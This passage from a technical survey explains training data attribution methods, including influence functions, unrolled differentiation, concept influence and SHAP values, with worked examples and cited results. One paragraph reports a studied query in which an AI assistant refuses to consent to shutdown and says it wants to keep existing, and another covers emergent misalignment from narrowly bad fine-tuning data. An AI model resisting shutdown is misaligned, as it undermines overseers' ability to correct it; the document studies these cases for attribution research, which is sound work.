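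### What the PBRF leaves out

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes how the trained network would change if it partly lost its fit to one training point and otherwise stayed as it was. This is often enough. For example, someone looking for wrong labels wants to know which points the network has difficulty fitting, and Bae and colleagues found the PBRF useful for that.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is a poor substitute for retraining for questions about the past, such as whether a network would have behaved differently had it never seen a certain document. Suppose the document helped the network learn a pattern early on, and the network then used that pattern in many other predictions. The PBRF penalises changes to those predictions, so most of what the document contributed stays in place. Its result also depends on the damping strength λ, which the analyst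 chooses and which has no counterpart in the network's training.

The high correlations in the last column therefore show that the algorithm computes the PBRF accurately, but not that the PBRF measures a training point's role in training.

### Retraining gives a range of answers

Retraining is also an imperfect benchmark for influence scores. Each run starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats a trained network as one draw from a distribution, and defines a training point's influence as the change in the distribution of outputs when that point is removed from the training data.

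Removing a training point changes the distribution of predictions across retrained models. This change is usually measured by the shift in the mean, but it can also be measured by the change in variance or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These measures can pick out different training points. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the mean prediction the most, while removing another shifted the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. A method that reports only average effects would miss the importance of the second point.

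Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." As a rough illustration, suppose that removing a training point changes the average test loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. A researcher would need about 800 training runs with the point and 800 without it for the measured effect to be twice its standard error. A comparison that uses one run of each will mostly measure chance, so even a perfect method's scores would correlate poorly with the results.

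### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers now usually remove many training points at once to get a stronger signal. The standard test is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) compute it from 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed share of the points. They train several networks on each subset and average the networks' outputs for a test point. They predict this output by adding up the attribution scores of the points in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the 100 subsets, averaged over many test points. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random scores.

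Averaging over several runs reduces the noise, and leaving out half the data has a much larger effect than leaving out one point. However, the LDS measures only ranking, so it would not detect that a method's predictions were all four times too small. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that the LDS measures only the mean, and they propose versions for other features of the distribution.

The test also assumes that the effects of individual points add up, which may be false even if every individual influence score is exactly right. If the four-point model's training set contained two copies of (1,1), the score f(1,1) would be 6/7. Removing either copy would lower it to 3/4, a drop of about 0.11, because the other copy would remain in the training set. The two drops add up to about 0.21, but removing both copies would lower the score to 0, a drop of about 0.86. This is a problem in practice because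 duplicates and near-duplicates are common in large datasets.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that when a group's influence scores sum to nearly zero, it may be because no member matters or because large effects cancel. They divided a random tenth of MNIST's training images into two clusters and found that, for several digits, one cluster raised the test loss while the other lowered it. They then used the curvature of the loss on the removed points to give each cluster its own weight. For a classifier of dogs and fish with 30 per cent of its training data removed, the median R² rose from 0.891 with a single weight for the whole group to 0.945 with separate weights. R² measures accuracy in size as well as in order. The predictions were compared with the PBRF, so the result does not show that the correction also improves predictions of retraining.

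### Bayesian influence functions

Another approach avoids inverting the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single list of trained parameters with a cloud of possible parameters around it. The probability of each θ is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²)

Each training point has a weight βᵢ, normally 1, and γ keeps the cloud near the trained network in the same way that damping does. Differentiating the average of any quantity φ(θ) with respect to one of the weights gives

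d(average of φ)/dβᵢ = −Cov(L(zᵢ, θ), φ(θ))

where Cov is the covariance over the cloud. If the loss on a training point and the loss on a test point tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, training on the first helps with the second. A program can estimate this by taking gradient steps with added noise, recording both losses at each step and computing their covariance.

In the four-point model with γ = 0, the covariance between the loss at (1,1) and the score f(1,1) is −3/16, which equals the change the influence function predicts for removing that point. The Bayesian version works even when the Hessian has no inverse, but it underestimates the size of the true change, −3/4, by as much as the influence function does.

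Kreer and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a network of about two million parameters. Its LDS was about the same as that of EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the Gauss–Newton matrix, and both did better than plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. It did worse on a small language model, Pythia-14M, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
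|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

All three scores are low, and the differences between them are no larger than the spread. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low Bayesian score to the difficulty of sampling the cloud. Even on CIFAR-10, the LDS varied substantially when they repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds. They conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions fail to capture the effect of individual examples.

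These results also bear on whether it is worth approximating the curvature more accurately. *Better Hessians Matter*, a 2025 study, concludes that a more faithful Hessian improves influence scores, and examines which approximation errors do the most harm. Curvature also helped in the CIFAR-10 results. But on Pythia-14M, EK-FAC was barely ahead of gradient similarity, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that leaving out curvature may be a better choice than it sounds. A more accurate Hessian can reduce only the errors in computing the PBRF, which were already small in most of the networks that Bae, Ng and colleagues examined.

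### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation follows a training point's effect through the actual training run, so it does not assume that training reached a minimum. Consider gradient descent with step size η on the whole dataset. Let r_t be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change as the weight of z goes down. Then r₀ = 0, and

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t + η ∇L(z, θ_t)

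where H_t is the Hessian at step t. At every step, z's current gradient adds something new, and the curvature of the loss shrinks or amplifies what has built up so far.

If training settles at a minimum, r stops changing, and solving for it gives H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), which is the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent without assuming a convex loss, though they do assume, among other things, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the run reaches a local minimum. The unrolled result then converges to the influence function plus a part in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof justifies influence functions in deep learning better than the original derivation does,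 but only for small changes in the weight of a training example.

The drawback is that ordinary unrolling has to store the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues avoid this with a method called SOURCE, which divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature h, the effects over a segment of K steps then add up to

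(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

times the gradient, where an influence function would use 1/h. As h approaches zero this approaches ηK, so a flat direction causes no trouble and needs no damping. SOURCE used six saved copies of the network in their experiments. It can also handle training in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning, where an influence function cannot tell when the network saw a point. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for unfinished or multi-stage training. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, also differentiates through the training run.

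Unrolling also has errors, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* using a test that removes almost all the randomness. They left a training point out of a single step, repeated the rest of the run with the same data in the same order, and compared the actual change in loss with the unrolled estimate.

One large error came from modelling the wrong optimiser. Most unrolling formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but engineers usually train modern networks with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and rescales the step for each parameter. When Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2 at the smallest step size they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for the larger Llama 3.2-1B.

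The other large error came from the linear approximation, and it grew with the step size and the number of training steps left. A small change early in training can grow in ways that a linear approximation does not capture. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the corrected formula had a correlation of 0.79 at a step size of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. Random differences between runs cannot explain that drop, because the two runs shared the same random choices, so noise only partly explains why influence estimates fail to predict retraining.

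### Influence changes during training

A training point can also lower the loss on another example at one stage of training and raise it at a later stage. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* with a two-layer network that learned the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. In the first stage, training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. In the second, it raised the loss on the sparrow, because the network now had to tell them apart. The influence peaked as the network learned each new distinction. Retraining the network without the dog and tracking the difference in loss throughout gave a similar pattern.

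Lee and colleagues also removed points for only short periods. The loss on other points changed most when they removed the points at the peak they had found with the Bayesian influence function. They found similar reversals in Pythia language models. Early in training, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the models predict the closing ones, and vice versa, but this relationship soon reversed as the models learned to distinguish them.

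An influence score computed from the finished network doesn't include the network's training history. Unrolled scores cover the whole training run, but they add up a training point's effects at each stage, so an early benefit and a later harm can cancel. The point may then score close to zero even though it affected what the network learned at both stages.

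## What do influence functions find in the training data of language models?

Influence functions usually find text that is relevant to a language model's output, but often not the text a person would have picked. When the output states a fact, most of the top results mention only one of the two things the fact connects. When the output depends on a rule of grammar, many of the top results resemble the construction without containing it. Retraining experiments show that such indirect evidence can affect the model, so an odd-looking result isn't necessarily a mistake.

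A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The test point is now a query, which is a prompt and a completion, and the quantity to explain is usually the log-probability of the completion. The training points are sentences or longer passages, often many millions of them.

### Making the calculation affordable

The influence formula needs the inverse Hessian and the gradient of every training sequence, both of which take a great deal of computation for a language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reduced the computation for both enough to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously analysed this way had 300 million.

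For the Hessian they built on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix G and ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Take a layer with M inputs and P outputs. Let a be the list of its inputs on some example, and s the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. The derivative for the weight from input j to output i is then sᵢaⱼ, and the layer's block of G is

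G_layer = average of (a aᵀ) ⊗ (s sᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The average runs over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC treats a and s as statistically independent, so it can average them separately:

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of a aᵀ and S = average of s sᵀ

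This makes the block easy to invert, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. Multiplying the inverse by a gradient V for the layer, arranged as a table with P rows and M columns, gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of G has 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million.

K-FAC is exact for the four-point model because the model's only layer has the input list (1, x₁, x₂) and a single output, so S is the number 1 and A is the Hessian. In deeper networks, a and s are rarely independent. For example, suppose a layer has one weight, and a and s are both 1 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 1/2, but K-FAC gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly, which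 requires another pass through the data. In this example, it gives the correct value of 1/2.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. They checked it against the PBRF, the altered training objective that influence functions approximate, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the random series that Koh and Liang used, and much faster when there were several queries, because the series has to be restarted for each one. Plain gradient dot products did worse. They did not compare EK-FAC with retraining, which would have taken far too much computation.

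Computing gradients for the whole training corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple search would repeat this for every query. One remedy was to run a keyword search first and keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive tokens with the query, but this missed influential text that used different words. For most of their results, Grosse and colleagues instead compressed the query gradients so that many would fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They searched at least 10 million sequences this way, which was still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

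Sindlinger and colleagues also compress the training gradients, multiplying them by a matrix of random +1s and −1s, which preserves dot products on average. For example, the lists (3, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. Adding the entries of each list gives 4 and 3, whose product is 12. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 and −1, whose product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5. With enough random combinations, the error is small. A program can store the shortened gradients once and reuse them for every query.

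They then score a training sentence by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

Ĥ^(−1/2) g_query and Ĥ^(−1/2) g_train

where the g's are compressed gradients and Ĥ is an estimate of the curvature. Plain gradient similarity sets Ĥ to the identity matrix. TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the average of g gᵀ over the training text and the queries, weighted so as to play down directions that dominate the queries. It takes the labels from the data where K-FAC draws them from the model's predictions, and so it follows the true curvature only loosely. K-FAC uses A and S.

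The cosine stops sentences with very large gradients from topping every list. It also discards the size of the effect, so these scores can rank training sentences but cannot predict how much the loss would change if one of them were removed.

### Surface overlap or shared meaning?

Later papers describe the findings of Grosse and colleagues differently. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise them as showing that surface features drive the influence scores more than meaning does. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites them as showing that influential text shares fewer words with the query in larger models. Both descriptions have a basis in the results, because the results changed with the size of the model.

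One query came from a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short runs of tokens with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two sequences shared few tokens with the query. The first was a science fiction passage in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

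The small and large models differed in the same way on other queries. When the assistant wrote a parody about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the small model's top 50 sequences all contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback". The large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies. For a search algorithm written with meaningless variable names, the small model's top result repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the large model's top results was the same algorithm in another programming language.

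Simple facts were an exception. Even for the small model, the influential sequences for "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

The results for the two middle model sizes, 6.4 billion and 22 billion parameters, mainly concern translation. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the most influence on an English query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of that query. The sequences had almost no influence on the translations at 810 million parameters, and their influence grew gradually with model size.

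The type of match depended on the layers used as well as on model size. When Grosse and colleagues computed influence from only the lower or only the upper third of the largest model's layers, the top sequences again shared tokens with the query. The middle third gave the most abstract matches. Computing influence from only the last layer, a common shortcut, could therefore make a model look more superficial than it is.

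This evidence for abstract influence consists largely of selected examples, and the selection may have made influence look more abstract than it is. Many top-ranked sequences seemed irrelevant and owed nearly all their influence to a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues treated these as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked sequence that remained. They say it is unclear whether the discarded sequences were errors or real influences. The queries also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained.

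When the query was a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address, the most influential training sequences always contained that passage, so the method can find memorised text. For ordinary queries, no sequence stood out in this way. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. Across the eight queries whose scores the paper plots for the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. These completions seem to have drawn on a great many sequences, each contributing a little.

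Influence also depends on word order. Grosse and colleagues made up a query, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured the influence of various invented training sentences on it. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the part about the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. They suggest that the model's lower layers process the preceding text and its upper layers process the text to be predicted, so training on the fact in one order doesn't update how the model handles the other. A full training run might still overcome this, since an influence function describes only small changes around the trained network.

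### Removing a property and then looking for it

None of these results show whether the model learned the behaviour from the text that the method found. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test for this. They choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and remove every training sentence that contains it. They train one model on all the data and another, with the same starting weights, on the remaining data. Then they look for queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, since the removed data probably accounts for that difference. Finally, they check whether influence scores pick out the removed sentences.

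Each grammatical query is a pair of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues rank training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. Precision is the share of the top ten that contain the property. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, called Common Corpus, and for facts also on Wikipedia. These are the results for the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model:

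| Property removed | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Best precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
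| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on the grammatical pairs and close to zero on the facts, where the model has to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings. K-FAC had the highest precision on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar had the highest on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method.

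The 86 per cent precision describes only the small share of pairs on which the two models differed. Accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 91.3 per cent after the removal, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. The result for facts also rests on a small share of cases. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, there were only 261 that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

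Facts also had a stricter definition of success. A fact connects two entities, such as Paris and France, and a training sentence counted as a hit only if it named both. In the top ten for Wikipedia under K-FAC, 19 per cent of the sentences named both entities and 66 per cent named only one. But the filter had also removed sentences naming just one entity, unless that entity was very common, so some of the sentences counted as misses were ones it had removed. The low precision therefore partly reflects the scoring rule.

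Other misses look like real errors. About 22 per cent of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the cosine, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

Shortcuts that save computation can also change the rankings that influence functions produce. In a small comparison, with only 16 query pairs for each pattern, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked the removed sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Compressing the query gradients as Grosse and colleagues did changed the rankings noticeably, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75 against the other schemes, but had little effect on precision.

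### The comparison with keyword search

BM25 is a standard keyword search that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It needs no access to the model, so an influence function that does no better is hard to justify.

In the test by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 found the reflexive sentences with 100 per cent precision, compared with 30 per cent for the best influence method. This is unsurprising, since every reflexive sentence contains a word like "himself". BM25 matched the best influence method on the question pattern and did worse on everything else, including facts.

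The result for facts depends on how the comparison works. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for the word "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 did substantially better. Chang and colleagues had earlier found that BM25 beat TrackStar, their own method, at retrieving text that states a fact. So keyword search is probably still the better tool for simply finding where a fact appears.

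Someone investigating a real output also has no incorrect version of it to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar influence results for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and words like "anymore".

Results for facts are similar in larger models. Laura Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. For reasoning, as the title indicates, Ruis and colleagues emphasise procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to carry out a kind of task. If that is right, a search for documents containing the answer to a particular problem would miss much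 of what the model relies on.

### Does indirect evidence matter?

When influence functions rank a sentence as influential but it lacks the property being studied, the method may be wrong, or the model may have learned from the sentence. Dai and colleagues tested this by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small models trained on Wikipedia, which differed only in their starting weights. For each pattern, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly show it, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then trained a new model without those sentences, keeping the starting weights and the order of the data the same.

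Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less. The effect was also specific to the pattern in question, on which accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on the other patterns.

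Many of the removed sentences had part of the relevant structure. For example, one pattern requires the model to match "themselves" to "patients" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential indirect sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive and its subject but no relative clause between them. Among the 11 patterns for which Dai and colleagues could measure this, the indirect sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

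For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of them at random did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. Direct examples may still matter, because the removed ones were a random sample and many others remained.

This is the best evidence that influence scores can find useful text that a person would overlook. However, it validates 60,000 sentences as a group and provides little evidence about any one of them. Some of the largest losses were on patterns the models had barely learned, including one on which they initially scored 31 per cent, where the removal may just have shifted their preferences among the test's sentence templates. Nobody has run the same test on the single-entity sentences that dominate the results for facts.

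### Tracing a trait

People who trace unwanted behaviour usually care about a general tendency, such as flattery or malice, more than the exact words of one response. The influence formula allows for this, because the quantity to explain can be anything that varies smoothly with the parameters. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the query with

f_v(x) = vᵀ a(x)

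where a(x) is the list of activations in one layer and v is a direction in that layer associated with the trait. The influence of a training example z on the trait is then, up to a constant and a choice of sign,

∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

In one example, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

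Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. Half of each training set was harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or faulty mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had another language model judge how "evil" its answers were. In most settings, removing these examples made the answers substantially less evil whichever method was used to rank them, and Concept Influence worked best. In some cases, training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples produced a worse model than training on all of them.

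Methods that need much less computation often did nearly as well. The simplest, called Vector Filter, computes vᵀa(z) for each training example and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, which has little obvious connection to malice, but it gave the best results on a real set of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on that whole set raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction score but an evil score of 0.8.

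Vector Filter measures how strongly an example expresses the trait, not the effect of training on that example. Its success suggests that when a trait is visible in the data, looking for it directly may be enough. Influence functions are more useful when the data that causes a harmful behavior doesn't resemble that behavior.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influence score predicts the effect of giving a training example slightly more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on a useful behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then selected the 2.5 per cent of examples that should encourage the behaviour most and the 2.5 per cent that should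 discourage it most.

Retraining each model with the selected examples deleted or counted twice had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Giving the examples other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each instruction but replaced the response. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses encouraged answering. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples.

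Rewriting an example can have a larger effect than removing it because the effect of rewriting depends on the difference between the example's new and old gradients, which can be large even when the old gradient is small. In the four-point model, the influence function predicts that relabelling the point (1,1) changes f(1,1) four times as much as removing it. A rewritten response also gives the model something new to learn, whereas removing one example leaves many similar ones in the training data.

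These experiments therefore suggest that influence scores are poor at predicting the effect of deleting examples but useful for choosing which examples to edit. This doesn't contradict the results of Kowal and colleagues, who used datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the examples that affect a behaviour are probably more scattered and easier to replace.

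### How far the methods agree

Attribution methods that accurately measured the same thing would rank the training data in much the same order. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. The methods fell into four groups, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words.

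Rankings agreed moderately between methods from the same group but little between methods from different groups. Agreement between groups varied by task but was similar across models. Kowal and colleagues found a milder disagreement between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence. The two methods use the same gradients and curvature, but their scores had correlations of only about 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

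Schoenegger and Roth also asked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. They think agreement on these pairwise comparisons may explain why such different methods often perform similarly in practice. Such agreement may be enough for filtering a dataset, where most of the bad examples only need to rank near the top. It is not enough for identifying who wrote the text behind a particular answer, such as to pay them or assign blame, because the result could depend on the method.

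## What does a SHAP value measure?

A SHAP value measures how far one feature moves a model's output from its average, taking the mean over every order in which the features could become known. Unlike an influence function, SHAP takes the trained model as given. The formula comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a payoff among players. To apply it to a model, we must also decide what the output should count as when we know only some of the features, which the theory doesn't specify. That decision can determine whether a feature gets half the credit or none.

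### Dividing a payoff among players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a payoff v(S) for every group S of them. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, uses the example of a three-person kayak, where the payoff is the distance covered in an hour:

| Crew | Distance (km) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Alice | 5 |
| Bob | 4 |
| Carol | 6 |
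| Alice and Bob | 7 |
| Alice and Carol | 8 |
| Bob and Carol | 7 |
| All three | 9 |

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol climb in one at a time, and each gets credit for the distance they add. In that order, the credits are 5, 2 and 2. If Alice climbs in last, she adds only 2. Over the six possible orders she adds 5, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the average, 3⅙, is her Shapley value. Bob's is 2⅙ and Carol's is 3⅔, so the three values add up to 9.

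For d players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A simpler rule would credit each player with the amount by which the total falls when only that player leaves the full crew. This gives Alice 2, Bob 1 and Carol 2, which leaves 4 of the 9 km uncredited. For the film review in which either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough to score 1, the rule gives both words zero. The Shapley value gives each word 1/2, because a word adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second.

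### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty group. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a player who adds nothing to any group. Linearity requires a player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of their shares in each.

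The proof starts with simple games in which the payoff is 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Anyone outside T is a dummy and gets nothing. The members of T are interchangeable and their shares add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games (plus a constant, if the empty group has a payoff), so linearity fixes the shares in all games. In the kayak, Alice and Bob cover 5 and 4 km alone but 7 km together, so the simple game for that pair has a weight of −2, and that game lowers each of their shares by 1 km.

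Each axiom rules out some plausible alternative. The split 5, 2, 2, which always uses the same order, satisfies every axiom except symmetry. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting, gives every group S the same weight. It gives Alice 3, Bob 2 and Carol 3.5, which add up to 8.5 instead of 9. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods that work by withholding features, identifies efficiency as the axiom that distinguishes the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value, and leaves open whether efficiency is always desirable. It seems reasonable for explaining a single score, since people usually expect the parts to add up to the whole.

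### Turning features into players

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had explained predictions with Shapley values before SHAP existed. Lundberg and Lee connected the idea with several methods that had looked unrelated to it. They observed that all of these methods replace the model, for one input, by a sum

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. One such method is LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through the network from the output to the features.

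Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy means that g equals the model's output when all features are present. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its credit must not be lower in the second. They concluded that only the Shapley values have all three properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this theorem also needs to assume symmetry, because crediting features in one fixed order has all three properties too.

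The constant φ₀, called the base value, is the payoff when no feature is known. In SHAP it is usually the model's average output. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of predicting the probability that a driver will crash. SHAP values explain the difference between that driver's probability and the average driver's, while LIME's values explain the difference from the average among similar drivers. SHAP and LIME can therefore disagree about a prediction because they compare it with different averages.

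### SHAP values in the four-point model

The model from the first section is f(x) = −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2, and the score to explain is f(1,1) = 3/4. Take the four equally likely inputs as background data, and fill in an absent feature with its values there. With nothing known, the average output is 1/4. Once we know that x₁ = 1, the average over the two values of x₂ is 1/2. The same holds for x₂, and with both known the output is 3/4. Each feature adds 1/4 whether it comes first or second, so

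3/4 = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4

where the first term on the right is the base value and the other two are the SHAP values.

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is its weight times the difference between xᵢ and its average, here 1/2 × (1 − 1/2). Lundberg and Lee's formula for this case gives the constant b as the base value. Here b is −1/4, so the base value and the SHAP values would add up to only 1/4. Aas and colleagues give the correct base value, b plus the sum of each weight times its feature's average.

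A feature with the value 0 can also have a nonzero SHAP value. At (1,0), x₁ gets 1/4 and x₂ gets −1/4, because 0 is below x₂'s average.

Suppose the model is instead the product x₁x₂, which fits all four labels exactly. The average output is again 1/4, knowing one feature raises it to 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. A feature adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 3/8. The base value and the two SHAP values add up to 1, as they should.

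You can't tell from these numbers that neither feature raises the output by itself. The product is 0 at (1,0) and (0,1), just as it is at (0,0). The model −1/2 + 3x₁/4 + 3x₂/4 has the same output, base value and SHAP values at (1,1), even though each of its features raises the score by 3/4 regardless of the other. SHAP splits the part of the output that depends on both features equally between them, so a joint effect can't be distinguished from two separate ones.

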